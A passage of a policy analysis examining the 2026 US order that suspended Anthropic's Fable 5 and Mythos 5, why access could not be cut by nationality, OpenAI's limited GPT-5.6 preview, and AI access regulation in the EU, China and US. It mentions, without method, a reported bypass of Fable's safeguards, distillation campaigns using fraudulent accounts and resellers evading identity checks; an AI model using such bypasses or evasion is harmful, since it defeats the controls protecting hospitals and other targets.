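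Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's announcement, gives an outside measurement of how long this took. Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model was still answering at 9:57 p.m. and had stopped by 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. His request failed with status 404, which web servers return when they cannot find something, and a message to use Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had withdrawn the model for all users.

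On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove put the number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter did not lift the requirement for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This order makes sense because Anthropic already knew who its Mythos partners were but did not know who its public users were.

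The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and admits it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

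Subscribers on the Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans could spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable until 7 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* described this as a stage before full availability, but according to Anthropic's own post, these subscribers would have to pay for Fable with usage credits after that date. The company gave no reason for the cap, which probably had more to do with computing capacity than with safety.

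Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

### What a selective cut would have needed

The letter was broader than the phrase "foreign nationals" suggests. It covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Read literally, this includes an American on holiday in Paris as well as a French student in Boston.

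Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the term "foreign person" covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents of the United States, and organizations incorporated elsewhere. A French engineer with permanent residence in Boston was therefore not a foreign person, but her employer was if it was incorporated in Lyon.

To sort its users, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location, citizenship or residence status, and where the customer's company was incorporated. It would have needed the same facts about people it didn't deal with directly. This table compares those needs with the checks Anthropic has.

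| What the company had to know | Closest existing check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Phone number from a supported country at sign-up; internet address | Users can travel, keep a foreign number or hide their address |
| Citizenship or permanent residence | Photo ID and selfie, for a small share of users | Most users; a driving licence rarely settles the question, and a passport doesn't show permanent residence elsewhere |
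| Where the customer's company is incorporated | Business registration number | Anthropic was describing this check by late August, after the order had ended |
| Who is behind a customer's API key | None | Everyone who uses the customer's software |
| The same facts for cloud customers | The cloud companies' own account records | Probably the nationality of each person who uses the account |
| The status of Anthropic's own staff | Employment records | Little |

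The last row would have been the easiest to apply. US employers have to record whether each employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work, so Anthropic could have cut off only its foreign staff. But some of them presumably worked on the model's safeguards, and the second letter allowed them access again.

Anthropic had very little information about the nationality of its public users. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* says new users must receive a code on a phone number from a supported location. This keeps out some people in countries where Claude isn't available, but a Canadian and an American can both pass. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from a Washington think tank, notes that users aren't asked for their nationality when they register and can easily disguise their location. Blocking foreign internet addresses would also not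 have affected the French student in Boston.

Anthropic's 2025 rule barring Chinese-controlled firms doesn't help either, because it depends on who controls a firm, not where it is incorporated. It allows a British bank, which is a foreign person, and bars a Chinese firm's Delaware-incorporated subsidiary, which is not a foreign person as Harvard Law Review describes the foreign-person rule.

Compliance seems to have been impossible for Anthropic in one Friday evening, but R Street's "completely impossible" seems too strong for a month. Anthropic could have switched Fable off for everybody and then readmitted people who proved that they were in the United States and were citizens or permanent residents, so it didn't have to find every foreigner. If 10 million people had applied, software had settled 99% of the cases, and a reviewer had spent five minutes on each of the others, the reviews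 would have taken about 8,300 hours, or a little over a week for 200 reviewers working five days a week. Some mistakes would have remained. If a million of the applicants were foreign persons and the check wrongly cleared one in a thousand of them, Anthropic would have made 1,000 exports without a licence.

People who use the model through an API key are harder to check, because the key doesn't tell Anthropic who they are. Suppose the firm whose software summarises contracts has 40 clients, with 25 users at each. Anthropic would need to know the immigration status of 1,000 people whose names it has never seen, and the firm may have only their work email addresses. The firm would have to ask its clients, who would have to ask their staff. Some staff might reasonably refuse to give that information to a supplier's supplier.

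Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, shows how far such a search would have to go. It told companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents that might call the models, and to find out whether foreign employees or contractors could reach them indirectly. Some software moves to a provider's latest model automatically, so a company might have been using Fable without choosing to. When an agent runs unattended, it isn't obvious whose nationality counts, though it may be that of the person who later reads the results.

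The cloud companies sell Claude through their own accounts. They would have had to collect the same facts as Anthropic, apply the same rule and start at the same time. Otherwise, a customer Anthropic turned away could have bought the same model from Amazon.

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argues that the order would have hurt far fewer people if Anthropic had collected its users' nationality. In the firm's view, not collecting it protected privacy but left the company unable to cut off only some users. This is true of people who use Claude directly, but collecting their nationality would not have revealed who was behind the API keys. It would also have created a record of the citizenship of a vast number of people, which thieves would want and governments might ask for. The firm itself worries that officials will be tempted by such a fast way to cut off access. The temptation would be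 stronger if they could do it without affecting American voters.

### Was the order justified?

The letter gave no reasons, so people had to infer the government's case from officials' other statements. The administration said it feared that hostile actors would get past Fable's safeguards. Sobhan reports that officials were concerned about military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. According to NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data*, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure government computer systems during a testing exercise. Other reports, based on anonymous sources, described a worry that a China-linked group might use the bypass to access Mythos's abilities. The Next Web advised readers to treat these reports as unconfirmed.

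The export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out a defence of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The defence is that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious choice was to stop access first and judge the technical merits afterwards, because cutting off access later can't take back answers that someone has already used to hack a hospital.

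Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if so small a finding justified withdrawing a model, no leading company could release a new one. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but it thought this order did not meet that standard.

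Two weeks later, Anthropic had tested the claim further and found that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable. Anthropic also reported that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both points come from Anthropic, which had a great deal of revenue at stake.

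More than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, supported the company's main point. In a letter asking the government to lift the ban, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They thought the ban might help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

Anthropic's tests are fairly good evidence that this particular bypass did little harm. They can't show that the next one would be equally harmless, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a method that broadly defeats a model's safeguards. But the same is true of other companies' models. Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, argues that no provider can make a model perfectly resistant and that a sensible policy would aim to make misuse harder. So the order is easiest to defend as a short pause while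 someone checked how serious the finding was.

The government doesn't seem to have done much checking before issuing the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the rules didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a Russian one, and R Street points out that the order did nothing to stop an American from sending Fable's answers to a friend abroad. Meanwhile, a Canadian hospital lost a tool for defending itself. Pausing access for everyone would have fitted the stated worry better, and that is what happened in practice as a result of the order. The eventual remedy, a filter, also applies to every user.

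The order may also have reduced trust in the United States. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

### How OpenAI held back GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the government treated OpenAI differently. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before any wider release. Axios' source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

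OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, for a few trusted partners. The partners could use the models through the API and the coding tool Codex, while everyone else, including ChatGPT users, had to wait.

It is less clear who chose the partners. Axios and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an item in an AI newsletter, both described them as government-approved. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It might have chosen them itself and then informed the government, or the government might have had a veto.

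OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because that would keep the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and defenders. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to a full release.

OpenAI opened the preview worldwide and launched all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Axios reported that Lutnick had wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the press reports describe the tests or the results that would have delayed the launch further.

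OpenAI managed the partial restriction that Anthropic could not, mostly because its task was easier. It had to admit a short list of organizations to a model nobody was using yet, so no customer lost a service. It could open access to particular organization accounts, much as it does in its trusted-access program, without asking about anyone's nationality. Anthropic had to exclude people by nationality, which it had never recorded, from a model already running inside other companies' products. When the government relaxed its order on Mythos, it also switched to a list of organizations and stopped restricting access by their employees' nationality.

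Two episodes in one month are limited evidence, but they show that an order to restrict some users can lead to a restriction on all of them within an evening if it takes effect at once and the provider can't tell which users it covers. A selective cut may be possible with a month's notice, but Anthropic had no chance to try one. There is no public evidence that the suspension prevented an attack, or that anyone used the bypass for one while Fable was available.

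It is also hard to know whether Anthropic did as much as it could have. Reddie mentions that shutting down access may have served a political purpose too. Cutting off only foreigners would have caused much less complaint in Washington than cutting off American banks and software companies. But if the company had misjudged its users' nationality, it would have broken an export order, so a cautious lawyer would probably have advised a full shutdown anyway.

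### Checks on nationality and location since June

In the same month as the order, Anthropic published a new privacy policy that allows it to ask subscribers for ID. Techzine suggested that the company might want the checks so that it could bring Fable and Mythos back. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said the change was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", NDTV reported. He is probably right, because the policy excludes business subscriptions and so could not have met the order's requirements. In August, Anthropic's help page listed the purposes of verification as preventing abuse, enforcing its policies and meeting legal obligations, and did not mention nationality.

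In October some users began to suspect that Anthropic was suspending accounts because of nationality. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, wrote on Reddit that the company had suspended his paid account immediately after he verified it with his Russian passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar suspensions, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which drew on the Russian news site Meduza. Tech Times UK found no independent evidence that nationality alone had caused the suspensions, and Anthropic's published rules don't make Russian citizenship a ground for suspension.

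At least one case may have another explanation. *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, from another Russian outlet, The Insider, describes a second man whose appeal had failed and who seems to have been in Russia at the time, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic also tends to ask for ID when an account already looks suspicious, so a ban soon after the check may have more to do with that suspicion than with the passport. This doesn't explain the case of the man in New Zealand, who says he received no reason.

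According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), a policy that took effect on 12 November again based access on location and ownership, not citizenship. Using Claude from an unsupported place or reselling access without authorization can lead to an ID check. Some Chinese passport holders reported that Anthropic closed their accounts after the check, including one it had previously approved, while others kept theirs. These mixed outcomes are hard to reconcile with a ban on Chinese citizens, unless the ban was enforced unevenly. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by then.

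Even an identity check on every account would have trouble catching people who complete the check for someone else. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed Indonesians who had opened accounts for buyers they never met.

According to Sobhan's list, none of the commitments Lutnick accepted in June requires Anthropic to record its users' nationality. If he reimposed the order, Anthropic would probably have to switch the models off for everyone again.

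## Can regulators require these controls?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic rested on export law, which officials normally apply to goods such as chips and machine tools. Laws written for AI mostly require less of providers. China makes providers act against users who break the law. The European Union lets officials ask for a restriction on a particular model but leaves everyday controls to the company. The United States has no general rule requiring AI providers to check their customers.

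### What the European Commission can ask for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these companies must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act lets them choose how to do this, so a provider could in principle comply by using strict filters without identity checks.

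Officials get their strongest power from Article 93 of the EU AI Act. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text doesn't set that condition for restricting a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably expect good evidence for this harsher step too.

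The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million.

A restriction could probably limit a model to vetted customers. It would be easier to carry out than the American order because it would depend on where the provider supplies the model, not on anyone's nationality. Anthropic and OpenAI already check location, though imperfectly, to keep out users in countries they don't serve.

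The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests anything. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This may be the most likely way for an access control to become a legal duty in Europe. For example, a company that offered to verify every user of its security model would have to keep doing so, while its competitors would not.

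The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, and it first used them by sending letters to companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the letters to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some letters asked about safety, security and how companies monitor their models after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

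According to Mondaq, the Commission sent letters about training data to more than 30 companies and has not identified the companies it asked about safety. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received letters on safety or copyright, which can make the safety inquiry look larger than it was.

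On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests for information. Arab48 noted that such a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

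### Vetted access in the EU's code of practice

Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may also comply in other ways.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists eight example safety measures, including limiting API access to vetted users and widening it gradually as the provider learns how people use the model. The code therefore permits a trusted-access program but does not require one. Signatories must restrict, withdraw or hold back a model "as necessary" if they judge its risks unacceptable. But each signatory defines and justifies its own test of acceptable risk, so it has a large say in when that duty applies.

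The code has stricter requirements on access for outside testers. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must publish their criteria for choosing the evaluators. A signatory can skip this for a model that qualifies as no riskier than a comparable one. The requirement comes close to a compulsory trusted-access program, but it would help a university's safety researchers and not the hospital's security team.

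EU law also limits how providers use their controls. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must give reasons when it suspends an account for breaking its rules, and larger platforms must also handle complaints. Anthropic treats some of its services as covered by the Act. Users banned from those services have a legal claim to the explanation that critics of Anthropic's appeals process have asked for.

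### China's duty to cut off users

China regulates how providers deal with users more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must respond as the law and the user's contract allow. It can choose to warn the user, limit the functions available, or suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

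The final measures added a duty for providers to sign service agreements with registered users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with an earlier draft. These agreements give providers a contract to enforce. The draft had required providers to collect users' real identities, but the final text dropped that article.

Other Chinese rules impose similar requirements. The Cybersecurity Law requires people to register for phone numbers and messaging services under their real names. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users through a phone number, an identity number or a business registration code, and to prevent unverified users from publishing. Chinese phone numbers are linked to identity documents, so a text-message code reveals more about a user there than in countries where people can buy SIM cards without ID.

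DomainTools found pre-verified TikTok accounts on sale, so a mandate probably raises the price of false accounts without ending their sale. The Chinese duty also exposes honest users to a risk they can't avoid. "Illegal activity" in China can include political speech, so a provider may have to report a dissident under the same article as a fraudster.

### Export law and one company's letter

US export rules cover information as well as goods. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig described the June order as the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

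It is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The Commerce Department has previously advised that selling remote computing power is not in itself an export, because the customer doesn't receive controlled software or technology. A model that writes working attack code is a harder case, because the model's file stays on the provider's machines but the code it writes might itself be controlled technology. Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days, apparently before any court had considered the question.

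Export law can require a provider to exclude people, but it doesn't require the provider to identify its customers beforehand, as Anthropic would have needed to do.

President Trump's executive order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June, seems to have taken a more cooperative approach. According to Anthropic, the order set up a clearinghouse in which government agencies share information about software flaws. Anthropic promised the government early access to new models and joint research, and wanted a voluntary industry standard. But it also wanted the rules for government involvement written into law and applied equally to all leading developers.

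### Customer checks for rented computers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers and assess the risk they pose. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) was an early detailed proposal to apply such rules to AI. It called for the US government to require these checks of companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, because anyone who doesn't own enough chips to train an advanced model has to rent them.

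Egan and Heim compared controls on cloud computing with controls on the sale of chips. A seller can't take back a chip, but a cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses and suspend the account at any time. Under their scheme, the government would set a computing threshold that captures only the most advanced AI training and adjust it over time. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report those that posed a high risk.

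The threshold makes identity checks practical, because very few customers train frontier models and nearly everyone else could rent a server without being checked. A volume threshold would work poorly for people who use a finished model, because it would miss someone who needs only ten dangerous answers. A rule for AI providers would need a different trigger, such as access to a model with reduced refusals.

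In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. American cloud companies would have had to determine which customers were foreign, verify the identities of those customers and their owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered rented computers but not chatbot subscriptions. The department hadn't issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the requirement to report AI training.

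California's legislature passed a similar rule in 2024 as part of SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train an advanced model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't tell developers whom to serve, but they must follow their own plans, so a promise to limit a model to vetted users would be enforceable while it remained in the plan. A developer can change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

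New York's frontier law, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published plans and incident reports. Illinois has a frontier safety law too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would preempt all three state laws if enacted. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review.

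The same bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). WLRN also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain ways of suspending or shutting down advanced systems, which could include cutting off users. Requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would have added little in June, since Anthropic did that in an evening. The bill might have mattered then if it had required them to be able to cut off some users and keep serving the rest.

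A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A House bill from late June would require frontier AI developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

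CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

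Anthropic's draft would correct much of what the company objected to in June, when the order came without a judge's involvement or stated reasons. It would also protect Anthropic from another such order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported seems unlikely to have met the threshold of 50 casualties if Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws.

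### Suing or sanctioning the copiers

Lawmakers have paid more attention to distillation than to customer checks, partly because existing law doesn't cover distillation well. Tiwari (2026) considers a copier who pays for access, keeps a valid account and stays within the rate limits (*Learning or Extraction?*). Copyright doesn't help the provider, because American courts require a human author and a model's answers don't have one. A contract binds the customer who accepted it, but not a company that buys the answers from that customer. The federal law against computer intrusion prohibits unauthorized access, but this copier has permission to log in.

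In *Compulife v. Newman*, a trade secret case, the defendants had hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a quote, but a federal appeals court held that using a bot to gather more than any person could was improper. Tiwari thinks a court might extend this reasoning to distillation. That would be difficult because an AI provider expects programs to send requests and publishes how many it will accept. She wants Congress to write a narrow rule about the method and scale of extraction.

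The campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026 were easier to call wrongful because they involved fraudulent accounts and a region where Anthropic doesn't sell. But a judgment in California has little effect on a reseller in Beijing. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building there where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, advertise openly and take payment in yuan.

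Sanctions might reach such companies better than lawsuits. The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, the government would assess foreign copying and publish a list of those responsible. It could then sanction them and add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. A House committee approved the bill on 22 April (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The vote was unanimous, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that wants changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

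The bill that FDD Action summarizes would punish people who copy models, and the summary mentions no duty for providers to check customers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidance on these attacks. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI also only makes recommendations.

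This table sorts the main texts by what they would make a provider do about access.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Effect on access controls |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Officials can require a restriction on one model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Permits vetted access; signatories must admit outside evaluators |
| China's 2023 measures, Article 14 | In force | Mandates action against users who break the law |
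| US export controls | In force; the June order has ended | Can mandate the exclusion of foreign persons |
| 2024 US cloud proposal | Not final when Trump revoked part of its basis | Would have mandated identity checks on foreign customers |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mandates disclosure, and makes developers follow their own plans |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Would mandate disclosure and outside review; officials could restrict a developer |
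| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Bill, approved in committee | Would punish copiers |

### What customer checks achieve in banking

Banks have the longest experience with compulsory customer checks. American banks must verify who their customers are, watch for suspicious transactions and report every cash transaction above $10,000. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that this system costs far more than it achieves. By the paper's count, in one year it cost $59 billion, produced 28 million reports and led to 275 investigations by the US tax authority. That is about one investigation for every 100,000 reports and every $215 million spent.

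Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes broad KYC rules for AI, chose a measure that favours its case. Other agencies, including the FBI, also use these reports, and a report can help an investigation that began some other way. Nobody can count the criminals whom the rules deterred from trying to open an account. Still, Congress has complained about the volume of reports. In 1994 it ordered the Treasury to cut cash reports by at least 30%, and in 2001 it found that they were again getting in the way of law enforcement.

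Other evidence suggests that anti-money-laundering rules have had modest results. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Under international standards, these firms should identify their clients. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. The checks that applicants face can therefore differ a good deal from those the rules require.

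AI providers would have one advantage over banks, which see an amount, a date and a recipient and have to guess what the money is for. A provider can read the request itself, unless it has agreed not to. But a person refused by an AI provider may find a reseller or an open-weight model, while most people who want to move large sums across borders eventually need a bank.

Cato also points out that criminals adapted to the $10,000 threshold by splitting their deposits into smaller sums, which Congress had to make a separate crime. Companies already split work among many AI accounts in a similar way and on a large scale, as they did in the campaigns against Anthropic.

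### Would compulsory ID survive in court?

In the United States, a law that made everyone show ID before using a chatbot would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995. In 1965 it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because many would be afraid to ask. A user who has to show a passport before asking about abortion or a foreign government's crimes is in a similar position to those mail recipients.

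The government would have two main replies. The first is that a chatbot's answers may not count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit. The second is that the Supreme Court has accepted some identity checks, including a Texas law, upheld in 2025, that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' age. That ruling was about keeping children from material they have no right to see, so it gives limited support to identity checks on adults who want help with a contract.

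A mandate limited to an unusually dangerous capability would therefore have a much better chance. Few people could plausibly claim that they need anonymity to write code for attacking someone else's hospital. Even Cato considers KYC sensible when a company gives a small set of partners early access to its strongest systems.

The Court has been more tolerant of government access to bank records. It upheld record-keeping requirements for banks in 1974 and ruled two years later that customers have no constitutional privacy interest in their bank's records. But in 2018 it required a warrant for detailed phone location records, even though a phone company held them. It may require similar protection for chat logs, which can reveal far more about a person than a bank statement.

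EU data-protection law lets companies process face templates and similar biometric data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. Consent to a selfie check is doubtful if refusing it means losing the service. To require identity checks, a legislature would probably have to create a separate legal basis with its own safeguards, or accept checks that don't need a face scan.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in 2012. It found no evidence that unlawful posts had fallen meaningfully, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites, where the rule wasn't enforced in practice. In 2011, hackers had stolen the records of about 35 million users of one Korean company's sites. The case concerned comments rather than AI, but the court had several years of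 results to judge by, which no AI rule yet provides.

### Who would carry the cost?

Cato opposes broad know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI mainly because it thinks regulators couldn't say which customers the rules should cover. Suppose a law required extra checks on "cyber-related activity". Routine patching could qualify, and a provider facing penalties for missing a dangerous customer would flag every borderline case. Investigators would get more reports, but less useful ones. A narrower trigger, such as access to a model that OpenAI offers only through Daybreak Red, would avoid most of this because the provider already knows who asks for access.

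Trusted-access programs check who the customer is because a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang can send the same request. Cato objects that the gang will lie about its identity. That objection is stronger against asking customers to describe themselves than against asking for proof, since a tester can show that the hospital hired her, while a gang member would have to forge or steal that proof.

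The records would also attract thieves. If a provider had to note which systems each security customer was testing, its files would reveal the weak points of thousands of organizations. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the provider to record that it had checked a customer's permission to test, without keeping a description of the systems.

Small providers would pay more per customer than large ones. To use invented numbers, if compliance costs $500,000 a year for staff and software, plus $1 to check each customer, a provider with 10,000 customers would pay $51 per customer and one with 10 million would pay $1.05. Large companies may welcome a rule that hurts their smaller rivals more. Legislators can exempt small firms by revenue, as California does for many of SB 53's duties, but a small firm can still host a dangerous model. Basing the exemption on what the model can do would make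 more sense.

Some customers would also leave, and the most likely to go are those who value privacy and those with something to hide. A provider could therefore lose honest users while the worst ones buy access from a reseller. If a rule applied only to American providers, foreign companies would gain some of that business. Egan and Heim raised the same problem for cloud companies and wanted the United States to bring other countries into the scheme.

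### What could an inspector measure?

A law that only requires "appropriate" access controls would be hard to enforce, while one that requires a particular method, such as a passport check, might soon be out of date. Regulators could instead make providers report how well their controls perform and let them choose the method.

| Measure | What it would reveal | How a provider could make it look better |
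|---|---|---|
| Share of use tied to a verified customer | How much of the service has a known person or firm behind it | Count a reseller as one verified customer |
| Time from first abusive request to detection | How long abuse goes unnoticed | Leave out cases whose start it can't date |
| Time from detection to revocation | How quickly it acts on what it knows | Delay the official date of detection |
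| Share of false applications it accepts | How good its vetting is | Recognise the inspector's applications |
| Share of bans reversed, and time to answer an appeal | How often honest users suffer | Discourage appeals |

The share of use that comes from verified accounts depends on what the inspector counts. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and has verified 20,000 of them, mostly large businesses. These verified accounts are 2% of all accounts but use 85% of the tokens. To judge the risk of distillation, the inspector should look at the share of tokens. The share of accounts is more useful for judging the risk that someone will get a few dangerous answers, because that person could use any of the 980,000 unverified accounts.

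Delays are also easy to misread. Anthropic's ten days in the GTG-1002 case, for example, ran only from detection. An inspector could also require the date of the first abusive request, but the provider would still report only on abusers it had caught. A provider that missed the slowest and most careful abusers might therefore look faster than a provider that caught them after three months.

Test accounts would solve part of this problem. An inspector could open accounts, use them to imitate the patterns of known campaigns without causing harm, and time the provider's response. Inspectors could test vetting in the same way. If an inspector sent 100 false applications to a trusted-access program and the provider rejected every one, the true acceptance rate would probably be below 3%, because at a rate of 3% the chance of 100 rejections in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. *Global Shell Games*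 shows that researchers can run such a test cheaply, by email, across a whole industry.

A regulator would have to judge providers on both how quickly they ban accounts and how often they make mistakes. If it rewarded only speed, a provider could improve its score by banning anyone its software flagged. A provider could meet a tight deadline more fairly by lowering an account's limits at once and deciding on the ban later.

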